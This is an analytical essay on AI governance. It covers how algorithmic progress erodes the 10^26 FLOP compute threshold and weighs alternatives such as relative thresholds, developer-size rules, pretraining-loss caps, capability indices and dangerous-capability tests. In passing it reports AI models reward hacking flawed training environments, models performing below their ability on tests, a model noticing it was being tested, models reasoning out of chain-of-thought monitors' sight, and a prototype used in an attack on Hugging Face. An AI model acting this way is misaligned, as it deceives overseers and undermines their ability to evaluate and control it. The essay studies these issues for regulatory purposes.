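Ablation experiments can avoid some of these problems. Researchers remove or replace one component of a model, retrain the model, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. The ratio of the new compute to the original is the component's compute-equivalent gain.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how individual design changes affected the efficiency of small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They varied components such as the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training, and the method for tracking word order. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that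 transformers replaced. The improvements' effects partly overlap, so multiplying published gains exaggerates progress.

Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, even after adding generous estimates for improvements they had not tested. The fitted curves imply a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar experiment that also varied the training text. They paired published model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is again well short of the product of the two gains, about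 44-fold.

The rate of 1.57 probably understates how fast a legal compute threshold loses its meaning. The runs were one ten-millionth the size of a 10^26 run, they included no synthetic data or reinforcement learning, and the benchmarks were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. But Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones, so a larger experiment would not necessarily show faster progress in every area.

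### Comparing benchmark scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a capability index, which works even when two models have not taken the same tests. They then assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is the model's score on the index, F is its training compute, k is the value of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within a generation share methods and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, every year.

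The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Using the original Llama family gives a fivefold yearly fall, while Llama 2 gives a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. If extra compute seems to improve models only a little, the formula attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods.

The same index can be used to estimate roughly what level of capability the 10^26 FLOP threshold represented. GPT-4 scored 1.60 with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Raising its compute to 10^26 FLOP with the same methods would add 0.168 × ln(4.76), or 0.26, for a score of 1.86. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in its June 2024 version and 1.97 in its October version, and Anthropic had determined that the model did not cross the company's biology threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, which probably took less than 10^25 FLOP, scored 2.16.

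The capability that GPT-4's methods could produce with 10^26 FLOP was apparently not very dangerous, and within about a year it could be reached with less compute than the threshold. Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic could not clear, scored 2.26. Reaching that score with GPT-4's methods would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, or between 6 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^27 depending on which Llama family supplies k. On this rough estimate, the order's threshold was at first well below the compute needed for a dangerous model. Rising efficiency reduced that requirement to around 10^26 FLOP by May 2025, and some dangerous models have since been trained with less. The index measures general ability and not knowledge of weapons, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But drift only shows how the compute needed for an old capability has changed, and a threshold that starts too low can become more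 accurate for a while.

### Tracking the cheapest model

The most direct method is to choose a capability, find the model that reaches it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that amount falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this with models from 2023 to 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. For the median capability level, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, which gave more influence to the levels with better data, was a factor of about 60 a year.

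Scher calls this catch-up progress, as distinct from progress at the frontier. It should be faster because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leaders' output. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the compute, a rate of about a fortyfold reduction in compute per year.

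The results vary between capability levels, from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest value comes from a level that Grok-3 was the first to reach, using a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, although algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. A critic replying to Scher's post added that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests. Scher accepted that limitation but showed that removing Grok-3 and another high-compute model left the median at 16-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

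Ho's best guess in the February 2026 article is 10 times a year, including gains from later training stages, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Applied to the October 2023 threshold, the main estimates give:

| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time | What 10^26 became by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small retraining runs, data included | 1.57× | 18 months | 2.6 × 10^25 |
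| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, extrapolated to larger runs | 2.1× | 11 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss | 2.8× | 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark index | 6× | 4.6 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's best guess, all training | 10× | 3.6 months | 10^23 |
| Scher, median | Cheapest model at each level | 16× | 3 months | 2.4 × 10^22 |
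| Scher, weighted average | Cheapest model at each level | 60× | 2 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last row can't be right for a three-year period. A single A100 chip at full speed performs 4.6 × 10^20 operations in less than three weeks, and nobody is known to have built a model of that class with so little compute. Catch-up is fast just after an expensive model first reaches a level, so a rate measured over a few months doesn't hold for years. Catch-up also can't start until somebody has reached the level, and no known model had used 10^26 FLOP by October 2023.

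Catch-up is still the right measure for a regulator who wants to know how cheaply others can copy a dangerous model, however poor the data are. The slower rates describe pretraining alone, and some of the agreement among them is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources with halving times of six to eight months. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Another, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimates efficiency from the falling price of running models, not the compute used to train them.

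### Methods that help more at large scale

The formula uses one halving time for models of every size. That works only if a new method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one, and many methods don't. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A high threshold would then drift much more than a low one, because a capability that used to take 10^25 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^24, while one that took 10^20 would still take 9 × 10^19.

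Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. In their experiments, it was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower level that took more compute to reach. When they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, the advantage of an early form of the transformer reached 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training text, which developers adopted after 2022, added another factor of 3.7. Together these two changes accounted for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Smaller developers benefited much less, and for runs of about 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have given only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware.

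Algorithmic progress since a compute threshold set in October 2023 should be measured relative to transformers, because every leading developer was already using them. The largest gains behind the 8-month figure had therefore already happened. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the baseline matters. In their analysis, the efficiency of a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at exactly twice that of ordinary transformers. Unless researchers have since found other methods with gains as large, pretraining algorithms alone should have weakened the 2023 threshold more slowly than the formula suggests.

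The evidence for this is extrapolated from tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters. Even 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is almost 8,000 times smaller than the legal threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales as the missing evidence.

Some methods help at any level of compute. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, combined three of them in a small version of GPT-2 and found a 3.5-fold gain. The methods they classed as dependent on large compute did nothing for the small models or made them worse. One of the three helpful methods, FlashAttention, mainly makes chips perform the same operations faster, so the three methods probably caused less than a 3.5-fold drift in thresholds measured in operations. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, writes in his summary, *How fast can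 algorithms advance capabilities?*, that such methods make thresholds harder to set because important gains can occur below them. But he attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain to methods that need scale.

Small developers can also invent methods that large ones then use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. That estimate includes only the compute for experiments in the original papers, and proving that a method works at full scale often takes far more.

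*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) seems to point the other way. It finds that technical progress has had its largest effects below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold. It also finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability, which is more than three years of drift at the 8-month rate. The two results are compatible if small developers benefit less from new pretraining algorithms than from better data and from imitating stronger models. In that case, the drift mainly helps developers with a few million dollars, good data and access to a leading model, and helps hobbyists much less.

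The scale at which a company tests its methods also affects the efficiency gain it reports. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a threefold gain. If it tests its new methods at the old scale, the gain is only 2.5-fold. The second figure suits a threshold better, because the question is how well a smaller run can reproduce an old result.

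### Reasoning, tools and distillation

The 8-month figure covers only pretraining, but much of the progress since 2023 came from later stages of a model's development. OpenAI's o1, introduced in late 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 77 percent on a test of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, scored 48 percent. Epoch AI thinks that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

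Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) expresses such jumps as equivalent increases in compute. It fits a curve relating pretraining compute to scores in one family of models, then uses it to estimate how much more compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model. The estimate was around tenfold, with individual results ranging from 1 to 100 times. A comparison of two Claude models suggests that the new training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, at roughly threefold each. A compute threshold captures little of either gain, because the new training uses few operations relative to its benefit and the longer thinking happens after training.

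The gain also varies by task. Mathematics and programming improved most, perhaps because a computer can check the answers, which gives the model a clear training signal. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. A compute threshold can therefore lose its meaning faster for cyberattack, where success is easy to verify, than for laboratory work.

An 8-month halving time combined with a single tenfold jump reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 226 over three years. That is a little over sixfold a year, the same as the estimate from the benchmark index. The match is partly luck, since the two calculations cover different periods, but it suggests that the 2024 and 2025 estimates conflict less than they seem to. It also means that adding the reasoning gain to the benchmark-based rate would count some of that gain twice.

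Longer thinking costs money each time somebody uses the model, so some researchers doubt that it belongs in a measure of drift. Scher answers that the cost is usually small compared with the harm, and cites a study in which a language model produced working cyber exploits for about $24 each. The critic of Scher's post replied that this may be true of easy tasks, but costs matter for the hardest work a model can do. Costs probably matter little to a criminal who needs one good answer, but they matter more to a company that wants to automate a whole department.

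Tools raise ability without any new training. OpenAI's o3 did much better on benchmarks when it could use tools, and Claude Code makes an ordinary Claude model far better at programming. *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an earlier estimate that a single improvement of this general kind, made after pretraining, usually helps as much as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times. A developer or user can add tools at any time, so a model that was harmless when a regulator examined it may become harmful later.

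Distillation saves even more compute when a strong model is available to copy. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's BERT model with 3 percent of the compute. But a student model can't easily outperform the best teacher, so distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without producing new ones at the frontier. If somebody has to train the teacher above the threshold first, the rule covers that training run, which gives regulators one chance to notice the capability before it spreads.

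Distillation also explains part of the gap between the estimates. Ho and colleagues left out the distilled models they knew of in 2025 to isolate the effect of compute in the final training run. Scher included them, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones anyway. Scher's choice seems better for judging a threshold, since a copied capability can do as much harm as an original one.

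### Wider access and stronger leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability, and the performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget gets a more capable model. Leading developers benefit too, so they can stay ahead even as others reach the leaders' earlier capabilities.

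Three imaginary developers with fixed amounts of compute show both effects, using the 8-month halving time:

| Developer | Compute used | Equivalent in October 2023 methods by October 2026 | Has the capability 10^26 bought in 2023? | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^28 | Yes | Yes |
| Follower | 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Small developer | 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 | No | No |

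The threshold still covers the leading developer's model, which is the most likely to show a new danger, but it doesn't cover the follower's model, even though that model now has the capability the threshold was set to catch.

Pilz, Heim and Brown also count cheaper hardware as a gain in efficiency, and it brings more models over a fixed threshold. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of their paper by Heim and Pilz, reports that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, a developer that could afford 4 × 10^25 operations in October 2023 could afford 1.1 × 10^26 three years later on the same budget, which would put it over the threshold. Meanwhile, better algorithms let increasingly capable models stay below it.

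Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between when a leader discovers a dangerous capability and when poorer developers gain it. Governments can use this time to prepare defences. The same arithmetic gives an estimate of its length. If compute needs halve every 8 months and chip prices halve every 24 months, the cost of a capability halves every 6 months. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would then catch up in about 40 months. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, catching up would take about 21 months.

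Both figures are calculated as if all developers had the same methods and budgets stayed fixed. Secret methods and growing budgets make the leader's advantage last longer, while published weights can end it at once. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cyber capability. This is much shorter than either figure, probably because the best open-weight developers have far more than a hundredth of the leaders' resources.

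*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds until dangerous training runs fit on hardware that nobody monitors. One A100 performs about 10^22 operations in a year at full speed. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, one A100 could train a model in a year with the capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 by about August 2032. If it falls tenfold a year, that date would be October 2027. The best reason to doubt the earlier date is that many of the most valuable methods for reducing compute help least in runs that small.

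## Choosing a measure that ages better

Companies and researchers have suggested that legislators keep a threshold meaningful by lowering the number, tying it to something that grows, or no longer counting operations. The models and incidents of the past three years show roughly how well each approach would have worked.

### A lower line for large developers

Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. The threshold has a decent record so far, with no established misses, though four of the six models that can be scored against it look like false alarms. It would probably cover most of this year's Claude models, which Anthropic puts at or below 10^26 FLOP.

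Lowering a compute threshold delays when it becomes outdated but doesn't prevent it. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 27 months of progress. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the cut offsets 12 months. The 10^26 threshold is already 38 months old, which is longer than either period. A lower threshold also leaves loopholes such as distillation open.

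David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the lower threshold on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models, so rules meant for advanced AI would also cover weaker systems. He also argued that rich companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

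Suppose compliance costs $1 million per model. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, that would add about 14 percent to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run and 1.4 percent to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run.

Whether Anthropic's proposal answers Sacks's objection depends on how it defines "large developers". If it uses a revenue test like the $500 million in California's SB 53, a start-up with a 3 × 10^25 model would be exempt from the main duties, and most of the objection no longer applies. If training such a model is enough to make a developer large, Sacks is right, because anyone with about $7 million to spend on computing could qualify. In EconoTimes' account, Sacks does not discuss the restriction to large developers. The comparison with 10^27 is also weaker than it sounds, because many leading models of 2026 stayed at or below 10^26.

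### A line that follows the largest run

A relative threshold covers every model trained with at least a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would solve the regulator's staffing problem by keeping the number of newly covered models fairly steady. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35.

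The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays stable because the largest run and the other runs grow together. In 2023, models in this range used about 90 percent of all the training compute in Kumar and Manning's data. If the largest run uses 30 percent of a year's total, a group that uses 90 percent has three times the compute of the largest run. If the group's average model uses a fifth as much compute as the largest, the group contains 15 models. The count would still be 15 if every run were ten times larger.

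Applying the rule to the six scored models, with the line set by the largest run known when each came out, gives this:

| Model | Estimated compute | Line at release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | False alarm |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | False alarm |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Correct pass |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | False alarm, barely |
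| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Hit |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 5 × 10^25 | Uncertain |

That is one fewer false alarm than the fixed 10^25 threshold produced, and possibly one more miss. The estimates are too rough for this difference to mean much.

A worse problem is that a relative line is good at finding the first model with a new danger but bad at finding later models with the same danger. Suppose the largest run, and the line with it, grows fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.8 a year (the 8-month rate). A model exactly on the line this year could be reproduced next year with about a fourteenth of the compute needed to reach the new line. If the original model can help a novice make a weapon, the copy can too, but the rule exempts it.

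The threshold also depends on the size of the largest training run, the figure outsiders know least about. If some company secretly trained a model with 10^27 FLOP this year, the threshold is really at 10^26, and most of the 2026 Claude models fall below it. A company with enough money could even raise the threshold on purpose by training one enormous model, which would exempt several of its smaller ones. The burden falls on the few developers at the top, where Sacks would presumably want it.

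### Rules attached to the developer

Counting the operations in each training run made sense while larger runs were the main way to improve models. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo warned in January 2025 that laws around the world rested largely on that assumption just as companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, now thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. But he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

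If that's right, a company's total research effort is a better measure than the size of any one training run. A rule could cover every sufficiently capable model from any developer whose revenue or spending on AI research exceeds a set amount. The regulator would know before training began which developers were covered.

A test based on the developer's size would have worked well in 2026. Any plausible version would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, the developers behind the known break-ins. It would have covered the prototype that helped attack Hugging Face without anyone having to establish the model's training compute, although SB 53's definition of an incident would still have been a problem. The test would be most likely to miss new laboratories and foreign ones. A revenue test would miss a laboratory that has raised billions and sold nothing, so research spending is the better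 measure. DeepSeek publishes too little to tell whether either test would cover it.

Auditors can check revenue easily, but research spending is harder to check because a company can label a training experiment as product maintenance. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. In their illustration, a company devotes 64 percent to capabilities research, 19 percent to serving customers and 4 percent to other research. They would then cap the share for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

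The auditor would have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, and the same experiment can be both. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a solution in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A company could count compute as safety research only if it published nearly all the resulting code and findings. It would then gain little by labelling commercial work as safety research, since competitors could read it.

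However, a rule for deciding who is covered would need to use the absolute amount of compute used for capabilities research, rather than a percentage. A company that uses 15 percent of its million chips for this research has 150,000 at work on it, while one that uses 64 percent of its 100,000 chips has only 64,000.

A revenue threshold would most burden large companies whose models are harmless. A bank with billions in revenue and an in-house customer service model would easily exceed the threshold, so the rule also needs a minimum for the model's training compute, perhaps 10^25 FLOP.

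### Pretraining loss and perplexity

The most discussed candidate of late 2026 measures how well a model has learned in its first stage of training. The model reads text it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, the loss, is 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. This is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

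In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the losses of the company's own models and argued that developers should use this measure to set shared safety standards. The models were tested on OpenAI's private code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At about 0.76, the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know which ones.

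Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes OpenAI's central proposal, under which developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example by having a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

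The first limit might apply soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI had an internal model at 0.732 in November, so at the newer rate it would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on.

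Loss has some advantages as a threshold measure. Developers can measure it before they start reinforcement learning, and it has no maximum score. It also avoids much of the drift that makes compute thresholds less reliable, because the measured loss falls when a better training method improves the results of a small run.

Past models give less support for using loss as a threshold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's level would have flagged GPT-4.5, at 0.876, which OpenAI did not rate as High in biology, and would probably have missed GPT-5, which it did. A loss limit would have worked better at Anthropic in 2026, where loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing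 writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because developers cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, and the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 12 for each. If one model splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, provided that both models read the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could assemble a shared set of test text fairly easily.

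### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own losses in return. He called the measure an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures from Kaplan's charts, which set each model's loss against its score on Anthropic's version of a capability index first built by Epoch AI:

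| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies tested on different text, so losses can't be compared across companies. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss only 0.002 lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, but it scored only 10 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

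Anthropic's newest models show a milder version of this. An unreleased model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Opus 5.5 scored higher in September, at 177.4, despite a worse loss of 0.243.

These examples rule out loss as the only measure. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, a limit based on perplexity "and other measurements". Pachocki had also named advances outside pretraining as one of four problems with the idea. The others were the difficulty of comparing laboratories, the lack of a link to tests that can guide decisions, and not knowing how low loss can go.

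Kaplan next objects that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. The finished product could be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't buy models for their pretraining loss. Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives some real text a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

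An auditor would notice the missing Z. To catch subtler tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out what the company had hidden. Even then it may be unclear what counts as cheating, because a company could have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once.

The last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards. If an environment is flawed, a model can learn to raise its score instead of doing the task. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed environments to some recent incidents.

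Kaplan also compared four models that went through later training at about the same time. In automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, they scored as follows:

- Claude Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Claude Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Claude Fable 5.2: 2.67

The larger the pretrained model, the better it behaved. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. The result also doesn't quite test his claim, because Anthropic would need to compare two equally capable models, one with a small base and a lot of reinforcement learning and the other with a large base and little reinforcement learning.

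There is also an opposing risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Nobody has yet shown which risk is greater.

Larsen and colleagues add a problem that Pachocki's list leaves out. Under a cap on loss, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the cap were lifted or a company broke it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it. Thieves could also steal the unused methods while the cap was in place. Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap, because a temporary delay provides more time and the standard could be improved later.

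Only companies that pretrain their own models would bear the burden, which is partly commercial. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

### A capability index

An index scores the finished model, so it picks up reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on any one of them follows an S-shaped curve:

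score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values that best fit the known results. If a benchmark has D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model with C = 130 should get 27 percent of it right and a model with C = 150 should get 73 percent.

On the similar index that Ho and colleagues published in 2025, a threshold of 2.2 would have included Claude Opus 4 and excluded both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had cleared. A threshold of 145 on Anthropic's index would have included o3 and excluded GPT-4.5, while a limit on loss would have done the opposite. A measure of capability should rank o3 above GPT-4.5, but that ranking doesn't show that o3 was dangerous.

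The estimates are not accurate to the decimal place. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a legal threshold were set at 155, nobody could say whether the model had crossed it.

The meaning of a point on the index is also partly a matter of convention. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 may not be the same amount of intelligence as one from 115 to 130. The post adds that people design benchmarks around the models they have, so a trend that appears in two measures may come from a flaw they share. This matters less for a threshold than for measuring speed, because a line at 145 only requires the index to rank models correctly.

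An index also needs constant upkeep, because models reach the top scores on its tests. The rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis now uses nine tests, and the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists another fourteen as legacy evaluations. A law that named particular tests in 2024 would now refer mostly to tests that are too easy for leading models.

Kaplan thinks an index is harder to cheat than loss, because a company that wants a low score must either make its product worse or lie. This seems right for models on sale, since a company can't easily advertise 90 percent on a test and report 60 percent to the regulator. The argument is less reassuring for internal models, which customers don't see. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, almost 7 points more than its best released one. Lifland and colleagues would add private benchmarks, so that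 developers can't train for them, and let outsiders test unreleased models.

Scores also depend on the test settings. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available configuration, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 176.4 may be too low for a fair comparison. A regulator would have to require the same tools and thinking time for every model.

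Running the tests costs little compared with training a frontier model, and most of the money would go to whoever keeps the private tests up to date. General-purpose models with no dangerous skills would still be covered if they were good enough at everything else.

### Direct tests of dangerous capability

A direct test examines the danger the law is meant to address. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of weapons planning, Claude Sonnet 4 raised novices' scores by 17 percentage points and Opus 4 raised them by 38, and Anthropic applied its new safeguards only to Opus 4. A statute would need an exact threshold between those figures, but nobody has shown what score on a written plan corresponds to a real attack.

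Direct tests have the best record of the candidate measures. They identified Opus 4 by its effect on novices and Mythos Preview by the flaws it exploited, both without using an operation count. But a test finds only the danger it was designed for, a company can test carelessly, and a model can perform below its ability. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, which makes careless testing harder to hide.

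Testing can itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so containment has to be in place before anyone tests how well a model can hack.

Lifland and colleagues would go further and limit the total risk a company may create, as judged by independent assessors. Their example is less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, which would allow up to about 11 percent over a year (1 − 0.99^12). They concede that such judgements are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse them. They still think it would be the best system if governments had time to prepare for it, because a company could earn permission to go faster by making its methods safer.

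A laboratory trial with human volunteers could impose serious costs and delays on a small developer. This is the strongest reason not to require every developer to run direct tests.

### How far AI speeds up AI research

The remaining candidate is a measure of what a company's models do for the company itself. Kaplan wants developers to track how much AI accelerates their research and how much of that work still has a human in the loop. This measure would have flagged Anthropic in 2026, when METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It would not have covered Opus 4's biological weapons risk or a criminal's use of Claude Code.

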